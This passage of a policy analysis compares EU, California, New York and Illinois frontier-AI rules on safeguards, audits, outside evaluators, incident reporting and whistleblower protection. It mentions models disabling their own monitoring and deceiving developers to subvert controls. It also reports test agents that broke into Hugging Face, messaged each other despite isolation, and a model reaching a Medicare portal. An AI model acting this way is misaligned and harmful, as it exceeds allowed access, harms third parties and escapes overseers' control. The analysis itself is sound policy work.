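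The code's examples also include safeguards for AI agents, models that act with little supervision, for instance by running programs or placing orders. The code mentions identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. If an agent placed thousands of fraudulent orders, an identifier attached to each order would let the shop trace them to one model and block it.

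The list ends with "other emerging safety mitigations", such as ways to inspect a model's chain of thought or defend against a model that subverts its other safeguards. For example, a model with access to its developer's computers might switch off the program that monitors it.

### What "appropriate" requires

None of the eight safeguards is compulsory, but whatever a signatory chooses must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Under the Future of Life Institute's edition, examples of that pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and signatories are to take into account how they release the model. A filter on the company's servers may be enough if customers can reach the model only through them. A model published for download needs safeguards that still work on other people's machines. The company might have to show that the model never learned the dangerous material,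 or that its refusals withstand further training.

The code does not set a number for "sufficiently", whereas China's content tests have fixed pass rates. A number would be hard to choose because the same test result can be adequate against one attacker and inadequate against another. If one attempt in a thousand gets a dangerous answer, a casual user who tries five times will probably fail, but a criminal who automates 100,000 attempts can expect about a hundred successes.

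A signatory that omits a measure on the code's safety list does not have to replace it, as it would for the security list, so a company without an output filter needs no substitute if its other safeguards are enough. But the safety commitment applies to more models, because the security commitment exempts weaker ones.

Signatories must also describe every safety mitigation in the Model Report, including how it meets Measure 5.1 and what its limitations are. The report lists the topics on which the model should refuse instructions and includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model. An official can compare these descriptions with the test results in the same report and ask, for example, why testers obtained answers on a topic that the model is supposed to refuse.

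### How the list changed between drafts

The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, mitigations under the draft "may include" three broad types of safeguard: changes to the model's behaviour, safeguards for deploying it in a system, and safety tools for other people. RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, a law firm's summary, adds that signatories had to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable level".

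Later versions had longer lists, but none made any single item compulsory.

| Version | Number of examples | How the text introduces them | General standard for the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Three types | Mitigations "may include" them, in Mondaq's summary | Keep risk below an "intolerable level" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Six | Signatories are "encouraged to consider" them | Proportional to the risk and state-of-the-art |
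| Third draft, March 2025 | Seven | Signatories "shall, as necessary" implement mitigations "such as" these | Proportional to the risk and state-of-the-art |
| Final code, July 2025 | Eight | "Examples of safety mitigations are" | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust under attack |

The word "shall" in the European Commission's third draft required signatories to implement safeguards where the risk made them necessary, but the words "such as" left the choice of safeguards open. In their summary of changes, the chairs called the safeguards they had added "optional".

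The same draft came closest to requiring a particular kind of safeguard in a separate measure on staged release. Under this measure, signatories "shall use best efforts to proceed in stages, as necessary" to keep the risk acceptable. The suggested steps were limiting access to vetted users, starting with a closed release before any open one, logging use, setting criteria for moving to the next stage, and retaining the ability to restrict access. A company could still have argued that its model did not need stages, but it would have had to defend releasing a very capable model to everyone on the first day. The final code has no separate measure on staging, which appears only as one of the eight examples.

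The final code also changed the general standard by dropping "state-of-the-art" from the commitment on safety mitigations, although one of the recitals that guide its interpretation recognises that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state-of-the-art. The final version of the measure adds an explicit requirement to withstand attack, which may be more useful than the phrase it replaced, because even the best available safeguard can fail within minutes.

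The final code also requires less detail about safeguards in safety protocols than the third draft proposed. The draft would have required signatories to describe the safeguards for each risk tier in as much detail as the science allowed, including foreseeable ways they could fail, and to state where no adequate safeguard yet existed. The final code requires only a "high-level description" in the protocol and leaves the limitations to the Model Report. The AI Office therefore learns about the weaknesses of a particular model's safeguards, but may learn less about the safeguards a company is planning for more dangerous models.

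### Safeguards and attribution in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have given developers two open-ended duties before they released a covered model or put it to ordinary use. They would have had to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" against critical harm and to ensure that people could "accurately and reliably" attribute the model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, to the model.

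The duty on safeguards would not have required a filter or refusal training. But courts could have compared developers' protocols, so a developer would have found it difficult to leave out a safeguard that every competitor used.

Attribution matters most for agents. If a hospital discovers that an AI agent has been copying its patient records, the hospital's logs may show only the address of a rented server. To identify the model, investigators might need the developer's records of who was running the agent and which commands the model issued. The same records could clear a developer whose model was not involved. They would also contain customers' private information, and the bill did not specify what to record or how long to keep it.

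Unlike the shutdown duty, these two duties were not limited to copies that the developer controlled. A company that published its weights would have had to consider whether its safeguards and any identifying marks would remain intact once other people had copies. The attribution duty applied only "to the extent reasonably possible", which would have helped a company whose marks someone else had removed. The safeguards duty had no such phrase, but a court might have reached a similar result by asking what reasonable care required.

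New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, kept the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place but not the one on attribution. The 2026 amendment replaced the safeguards duty with a requirement, like SB 53's, that a developer describe its approach to ten subjects. Neither law includes attribution among them. If a developer's protocol promises only refusal training, the state cannot fault the developer for having no filter or for keeping no record of what its agents do.

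Tracing is optional in the EU code as well. Besides the example about agents in Measure 5.1, the code lists watermarks and privacy-preserving logs among possible ways to monitor a model after release. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's third draft that there was "no general requirement to use specific techniques, such as logging or licensing". However, signatories must investigate serious incidents, which is difficult without records, so they have a practical reason to keep some.

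### Whether the methods are too unsettled to prescribe

Some people who commented on the first draft of the EU code wanted more detail about which safeguards it required. In response, the chairs added a non-binding list of safeguards to the European Commission's second draft. They wrote that the field had "few established solutions that are known to work", and that a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". They preferred to require that safeguards be proportionate to the risk.

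The final code's provisions on the Model Report state that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour may make future instances of that behaviour harder to identify. A law that required such training could therefore leave a developer with a model that looked safer in tests but was harder to monitor.

A developer can also satisfy some rules easily without achieving their purpose. For example, a developer required to filter outputs could install a program that blocks a few alarming words and stops almost nobody. Partly for this reason, the chairs removed numerical targets for monitoring from the third draft, describing them as inflexible and "vulnerable to specification gaming".

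These are good reasons not to write a particular training method into law, but they do not explain why the safety list had to be so much weaker than the security list beside it. In the second draft, signatories' security measures "will include" a long series of specific steps, with conditions attached where the technology was immature. For example, signatories had to adopt confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is processing them, "once available and practical". The chairs could have written a similar condition for an output filter. They did have more to build on in security, because the draft could refer to established technical standards there, while it cited none for refusals or filters.

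The chairs' claim about the state of the field is also a judgment from December 2024, and they gave no measurements to support it. Whether it still holds depends on how well refusals and filters in current models resist attack. An attack success rate means little unless we also know how skilled the testers were, how long they had, and whether the answers they obtained would have helped a criminal. We also need to know how often the safeguard blocks legitimate work, because a filter that refused every question about biology would be robust but nearly useless. Results can also become outdated. If a company's safeguards become materially less effective, the final code treats that as a reason to reassess its whole protocol.

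*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the code's third draft with leading companies' public documents, collecting relevant passages for each measure. Such a comparison can show which safeguards companies claim to use, and so which ones a law could require without much disruption, but not whether those safeguards work.

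Poor test results would not necessarily support the chairs' position either. If refusals often fail, a law should not rely on them alone, but that is also a reason to require a second safeguard. There is less reason to call the field unsettled if refusals and filters hold up well.

A law can name a type of safeguard without naming a technique, which is the best reply to the chairs. It could require any developer that hosts a highly capable model to check requests or answers for help with mass-casualty weapons, and let the developer decide how. It could also let the developer substitute something equally effective, as the EU code already does for security. An authority could then act against a developer that had neither a check nor a substitute, without first proving that its safeguards as a whole were inadequate. The third draft's measure on staged release took a similar form, naming the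 type of safeguard and offering several ways to carry it out.

A minimum of this kind would still need a test of quality, or a program that blocks a few alarming words would satisfy it. Measure 5.1 already includes such a test, because it requires safeguards to withstand attack. The minimum would also deprive legitimate users of some benefits. The second draft encouraged signatories to consider the benefits lost through a safeguard, and the final code favours precise methods that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A rule that named only the type of safeguard would leave developers free to make it more precise.

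The reply works less well for models that anyone can download. Their developers cannot check requests on other people's computers, so a law would have to name a different type of safeguard, such as filtering the training data or delaying release of the weights. Filtering might not remove enough, and if an authority found it inadequate, it could require little else except that the developer not publish the weights.

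## Audits and evaluations by outsiders

Most of what the authorities know about a model's dangers and safeguards comes from the company that sells it. An outsider can check this information by auditing the company to see whether it has obeyed the law and followed its own safety protocol. An outsider can also evaluate the model itself, for instance by trying to get it to plan a cyberattack.

Audits and external evaluations can each miss problems that the other would find. If a developer promises ten tests and runs them all, an auditor may report that it kept its promise, even if the tests were too easy to reveal that the model can help make a nerve agent. An outside evaluator might discover that ability but never learn that the company keeps the model's weights on an unguarded server. SB 1047 and a new Illinois law require audits, the EU code requires external evaluations, and SB 53 and the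 amended RAISE Act require neither.

### The yearly audit in SB 1047

Under the California Legislature's bill, the developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of section 22603, which contained almost all the developer's duties, including the shutdown capability, cybersecurity, testing and the release ban. Many of these duties depended on what was reasonable. For example, an auditor who found the model's weights protected by a single password would have had to decide whether that was reasonable for such a powerful model, and lawyers could have disagreed at length about the answer.

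The bill let the auditor see unredacted documents as necessary but did not mention access to the model. An auditor who doubted a test result could at least have checked it against the detailed records the developer had to keep.

The auditor's report had to assess the developer's steps to comply and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. It also had to identify any violations and recommend improvements. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the developer had to publish a copy, redacted only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full text.

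The bill required the audit to be independent but did not define independence. It gave a state agency until January 2027 to issue binding rules on the subject, a year after the audit requirement was to begin. Until then, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, which probably offered little help in judging a test for biological weapons.

Auditors could also have been liable. The bill banned them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and the attorney general could have sought fines from those who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. The limits on these fines appear to be the same as for computing providers, but the clause is poorly drafted. It ties the limit for a first violation to the section on computing clusters. It also singles out the paragraph on publishing the report, which binds the developer, when the legislature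 probably meant the next paragraph, on misrepresentation. An auditor who lied would still have been liable despite this error, because lying is intentional.

An earlier version of the bill, proposed by a committee of the California Legislature in June 2024, would have let auditors block a model's release. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Under the final bill, audits would have begun in 2026, but a developer could have kept selling its model after a damning report until the attorney general persuaded a court to intervene. The certificate requirement would have protected better against reckless releases, but a shortage of accredited auditors could have delayed safe models.

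### Third parties in the laws of California and New York

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms. The attorney general's grounds for seeking a penalty under the amended RAISE Act do not include failing to hire an auditor. The version passed in June 2025 may have required audits. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, written while the bill awaited the governor's decision, lists third-party audits of compliance among the bill's duties. This is only moderate evidence, because news summaries sometimes rely on earlier drafts. If the duty was in the June 2025 text, the 2026 amendment removed it.

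The remaining requirements concern evaluation more than audit. Under the New York State Legislature's amended text, a large developer's protocol must cover ten subjects, including the use of third parties. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could lawfully report that, unless it had committed to using them in its protocol.

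The law firm Akerman observes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their protocols. The attorneys general can sue developers that break them, but only if they find out. People outside the company learn of a missed test only if an employee reports it or the company's own publications reveal it.

### Evaluators before release under the EU code

Signatories to the EU code agree that independent external evaluators will normally test the model, in addition to the company's own team, as part of the full risk assessment (Appendix 3.5 in the Future of Life Institute's edition). The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned and experience of evaluating models. They must also have their own security procedures and agree to protect commercially confidential information if they need to see it. A virologist who has never tested a model might qualify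 in a team with a skilled model tester who knows no virology, but neither would qualify alone.

The signatory has to give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, this includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chains of thought, the system prompt, and past test results. The signatory may run background checks on evaluators who could access the weights. It may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their express permission, since it could otherwise train the model to pass those particular tests and make the next evaluation less informative.

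A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It also does not need them if it searched early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified, but could not find any who were qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations, so a company that searches first and then tests needs to start at least eight weeks before its decision.

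The exception for a failed search is reasonable while few people can do this work, because a strict rule would make a model's release date depend on when evaluators were available. But a company might also fail because it offered terms that no good evaluator would accept. The code provides some protection against this by requiring the company to explain in its Model Report why the exception applied, and to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If its competitors found evaluators for the same risk in the same months, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt the explanation.

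When outsiders do test the model, the signatory explains why it chose them and whether their input affected its decision to proceed. It also includes any available reports from the evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. The signatory can release the model over an evaluator's objections, but would then have to defend that choice to officials who may have the evaluator's report.

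The code is much weaker on audits. Signatories check their own adherence to their protocols, and Measure 8.1 calls for outside assurance about their risk management only "as appropriate". Outside security reviews are also conditional.

### Evaluators after release, and retaliation

Because some dangers appear only once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to a matching version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' chains of thought where available. The same exception for similarly safe models applies. Signatories publish criteria for choosing among applicants and may set stricter ones for the less protected version. They can provide access online, on their own premises or on hardware they supply.

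Evaluators who find an embarrassing flaw have reason to fear the company's reaction. It might sue them for breaking its terms of service, or close their accounts. Signatories promise not to retaliate by legal or technical means against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
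- intentionally access or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law;
- intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten the company or others;
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure cannot let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Waiting would clearly be justified if publication would reveal a method for extracting weapons instructions before the company had blocked it.

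The promise appears in the measure on monitoring after release. Appendix 3.5 does not repeat it for evaluators who test the model before release, so they presumably have to negotiate similar protection in their contracts. The promise also does not clearly cover a researcher who tests the model through an ordinary customer account without applying to be an evaluator. This omission is significant because a company cannot easily stop someone it has rejected as an evaluator from becoming a customer.

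### The audit duty in Illinois

Audits returned to American law in 2026 with Illinois's SB 315. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law's independent verification with earlier laws' reliance on developers' own documents and reports of compliance. Apart from the audit, the California, New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that already complies in California and New York may therefore need to do little more in Illinois than hire an auditor.

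The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a safety protocol also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that week would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

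The auditor required by the Illinois Act checks whether the company has complied with section 10, which covers writing, publishing and following the protocol, reporting on new models, summarising the risks of internal use, and not making false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor does not have to test any models. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes the law more broadly, as enabling independent inspections of AI systems.

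The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is in another part of the Act, not in Section 10. An auditor would still look at incidents to some extent, because the protocol must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

The table compares this audit with the one California's governor vetoed.

| | SB 1047 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Nearly all the developer's duties, including whether its precautions were reasonable | Whether the developer published what it had to and followed its own protocol |
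| Independence | Required, with the details left to a state agency | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Expertise | Left to best practices and the agency's rules | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
| State's access to the report | Full text for the attorney general on request | Redacted copy |
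| If the developer has no audit | A court order, or a fine if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Fines for auditors | Yes | None in the Act |

The Illinois Act has clear rules on auditor independence, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is guaranteed. To limit this, the Act requires the auditor to name everyone involved in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and kinds of information used. Readers could then see, for example, if a report relied on a few interviews and no test records.

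Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require them to read this material on its premises and may restrict taking notes, copying and removing documents. These limits are understandable for files that describe how a model could help build a weapon, but they make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding later, because the evidence stays with the company.

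Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois Act also lets officials ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". Elsewhere the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps through a lawsuit.

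Illinois may let developers comply with a federal law or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal text requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Those audits must cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment, which on a literal reading is more than Illinois requires of its own auditors. New York's similar provision applies only to incident reports and has no audit condition.

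### What an Illinois auditor would find

The audit would work well against a developer that promises ten demanding evaluations but skips one to meet a launch date. The auditor would find the gap by comparing the protocol with the test records. If the deviation was material, the report would have to describe it and give the company's reasons. The attorney general could then seek a fine for the broken promise. Officials in California and New York could also use the published report if the company followed the same protocol there.

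Like California, Illinois sets no minimum standard for the protocol, so a developer that promises only a biology quiz, and gives it to every model, would probably pass the Illinois audit. The auditor's recommendations concern compliance with the Act, not better tests. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to report that a quiz was not reasonable care. The Illinois audit may even give a developer more reason to promise little, because someone is more likely to discover a broken promise.

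The auditor also has to check for false statements about catastrophic risk, and could report a company that advertised its model as safe based on one quiz. An outside evaluator would be more likely to expose the weakness by getting the model to do something the quiz didn't test. But Illinois, like California and New York, leaves the use of outside evaluators to the developer's protocol.

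## Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

The American laws and the EU code also require developers to report serious incidents within days. A government that relied on annual audits alone might learn of an accident many months late. Some of these texts protect employees who speak up about incidents that their employer has decided not to report.

### Who reports, to whom and how fast

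| Text | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of covered models | California's attorney general | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | All frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Large developers | New York's attorney general and its homeland security and emergency services division | 72 hours |
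| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | All frontier developers | New York's AI office | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| EU code | Signatories | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |

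The copy of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the same 24-hour rule for urgent warnings as New York's law. The warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects other reports. Law firms often contrast the deadlines for those other reports, which are 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

The laws also differ on when the reporting period begins. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the governor's memorandum, which described 72 hours from the moment a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company could have postponed that moment by leaving its investigation unfinished. The New York State Legislature added a second trigger, so the period also begins when a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an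 incident has occurred. The Act joins the two triggers with "or", so a company might claim the later date, but that reading would make the second trigger pointless. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about the start date.

A report filed within three days is bound to have little detail. In both states it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later but does not have to.

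According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the EU code, a signatory's first report on an incident must also cover the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then file a final report within 60 days that includes the root cause and any safeguards that failed. The AI Office should therefore receive more detail than New York, although New York may receive its first report sooner.

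The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries of these reports, which California will publish from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Both states exempt the reports themselves from public records laws.

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature defined an incident in SB 1047 as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- a model acts on its own, other than at a user's request;
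- someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights "escape";
- important technical or administrative controls fail;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, in AGORA's copy, had almost the same list of incidents as California's law, but required only that an incident provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", even if nobody was hurt. New York's wording fits some incidents more easily than California's. For example, an agent that breaks out of a test environment and does no damage may not make a catastrophe any more likely, but it does provide evidence that the model is more dangerous than its developer believed.

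SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define an incident much more narrowly. Three of their four categories require harm that has already happened. The first is unauthorised access to, alteration of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, presumably on the scale that the Acts set for such a risk. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury.

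Under this definition, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to tell either state unless someone was hurt. The 24-hour rule has the same gap, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident". A developer that expects its model to cause a first death within a day may have no duty under these Acts to warn anyone beforehand.

The fourth category, the exception, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. A model that bypasses a control without deceiving anyone may not qualify.

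The EU code also defines reportable incidents mostly by their results, but its thresholds are far lower. Developers must report even a single death or a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved, even indirectly, triggers this duty.

A signatory to the code could dispute whether a breach that harmed nobody is a "serious incident". Article 3 of the AI Act defines that term by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list cybersecurity breaches separately. The code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. The AI Office could reply that the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which implies that signatories must report them.

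### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In another case, an AI model gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September.

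| Text | Status in summer 2026 | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Probably reportable | Reportable if the model acted on its own and the incident raised the risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Repealed | Very probably reportable | Reportable if the model acted on its own and this was evidence of a higher risk |
| SB 53 | In force | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI | Only if the model deceived its developer, or people were hurt |
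| RAISE Act, as amended | Not yet in effect | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU code | In use | Reportable if the breach was serious | Reportable by a signatory if the breach was serious |

The agents at Hugging Face attacked a real company, and the controls that should have contained them failed. Both facts fit SB 1047's list. OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that the breach revealed a danger without increasing it, because a model had just carried out a cyberattack that nobody requested. OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July.

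SB 53 was the only American text in force, and its incident rule may not have required OpenAI to report anything to California. A break-in at a software company does not normally injure anyone or cause $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the rule's category on deception. METR's August report on the incident found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Getting around isolation is not necessarily deception, so the state would have needed evidence that the agents had tried to mislead OpenAI. The exclusion for tests would probably not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their willingness to deceive it.

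OpenAI has signed the EU code, whose reporting commitment applies throughout a model's life, including before release. If the breach was serious, the first report was due on 25 July, five days after OpenAI linked the breach to its agents. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act on 2 August, eight days after that deadline.

The Medicare case is harder to judge. Three months passed between the access and the disclosure, but every deadline depends on when the developer knew, so the gap alone does not prove that a report was late. How serious the breach was depends on what the model reached and did there. The code's five-day rule also covers incidents outside Europe, although a company might argue that one Australian portal has little bearing on risks to the European market.

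None of the ordinary reporting rules would have required the developer to tell the Australian government, or OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, because each rule requires developers to report to the authorities of the jurisdiction that adopted it. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to warn the victim.

Victims can also report incidents. California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, and New York will too, but neither state has to review them. The reporting form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, and an outsider such as Hugging Face would rarely know whether a model had deceived its developer.

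### New York's summaries of risk from internal use

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test rather than a product. Developers also use their most capable models to write software and do research, often before customers can buy them. New York's AI office should get some warning of the dangers of such testing and internal use from the summaries that large developers must send it every three months.

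The summaries cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of the developer's models, but the Act does not separately require an assessment each quarter. It requires a safety protocol that describes in detail how the developer assesses and manages this risk, so a developer that promises one assessment a year may have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters. The Act also does not define "internal use", so a company could argue that an evaluation like the one in July does not count.

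California has required similar summaries since January 2026, but a large developer there can choose a different schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the developer notifies the state in writing. In New York, the office has to agree to a different schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider negotiating for less frequent summaries, so the office may soon have to decide how much time to allow between them.

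Confidentiality should make companies more candid. The office must restrict access to authorised staff, but it can pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The exemption from public records requests appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone seeking a summary could argue that the exemption does not cover it, though a court would probably correct the mistake.

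### Whistleblowers in California

The California Legislature's SB 1047 would have barred developers from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and from punishing employees who did. Employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's main section or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the developer had broken no law and the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

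The protection covered corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and keep the records for seven years. The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, with sensitive details removed, if that served the public interest.

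MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes these provisions as among the less controversial parts of SB 1047. It reports that after the veto, Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, put them into SB 53 before that bill had any safety reporting rules.

The enacted law protects fewer people. A "covered employee" must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and the definition no longer mentions contractors or advisers. An engineer on a team that tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify, but a salesperson who overheard the results probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the Act.

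The grounds for protection are also narrower. Unless they are reporting a violation of the Act, employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Act does not protect disclosures to journalists.

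SB 53 makes it easier for a covered employee to win in court. Once the employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard for a civil case, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a judge deciding whether to intervene before the case is decided must consider whether the retaliation would deter colleagues from speaking up. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates.

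### How New York's protection disappeared

As introduced in March 2025, New York's RAISE Act would have barred large developers and their contractors from retaliating against employees who disclosed an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm to the developer or the attorney general, or threatened to do so. It also protected contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers, and applied whether or not the developer had broken the law. The penalty was up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, payable to the employee, which was trivial for a company that spends more than $100 million on training. A court could also have ordered the company to stop retaliating.

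Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described the employee section in May as part of the pending bill. Open States, a database of state legislation, lists amended versions on 3 and 9 June and passage on 12 June. The text that passed had no employee section, so one of those amendments removed it.

The 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act did not restore whistleblower protection, even though it copied much of the rest of California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists this omission among the differences between the two laws. Employees in New York can report a critical safety incident to the state, as any member of the public can, but they depend on general employment law for protection against dismissal. The Act leaves that law in place.

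### The limits of the EU code

Signatories to the EU code promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Measure 8.3 in the Future of Life Institute's edition gives examples of signs of one, such as telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. These are only examples, so a signatory that dismissed a whistleblower would not automatically breach the code, though it would find it harder to claim a healthy culture.

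The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the EU's code of practice does not change, gives binding protection to people who report breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code considered the existing protections limited. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the chairs recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication, response deadlines, and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets.

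A narrow definition of an incident can also weaken protection for employees. For example, a company might discover that its agents have broken into another firm and decide not to report it because nobody was hurt. An engineer there fears that the agents could attack a power grid next and tells the attorney general. SB 1047 would have protected the engineer for reasonably believing that the model posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, if the company was right that it owed no report, the engineer would have to point to a specific and substantial danger, because the missing report would not be a violation. The RAISE Act gives no protection in either case. In Europe, the engineer would be safer reporting a suspected breach of the AI Act than a danger that might be legal.

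## Safeguards listed in US federal bills

By December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the frontier AI safety bills before it. Several of these bills, proposed since 2023, would have a federal body license developers, review their test results or run the tests. The California and New York laws instead let the developer decide whether a model is safe enough to release, under a protocol it wrote itself.

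### The licensing framework and executive order of 2023

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a future law, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces. The framework would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with a new independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents.

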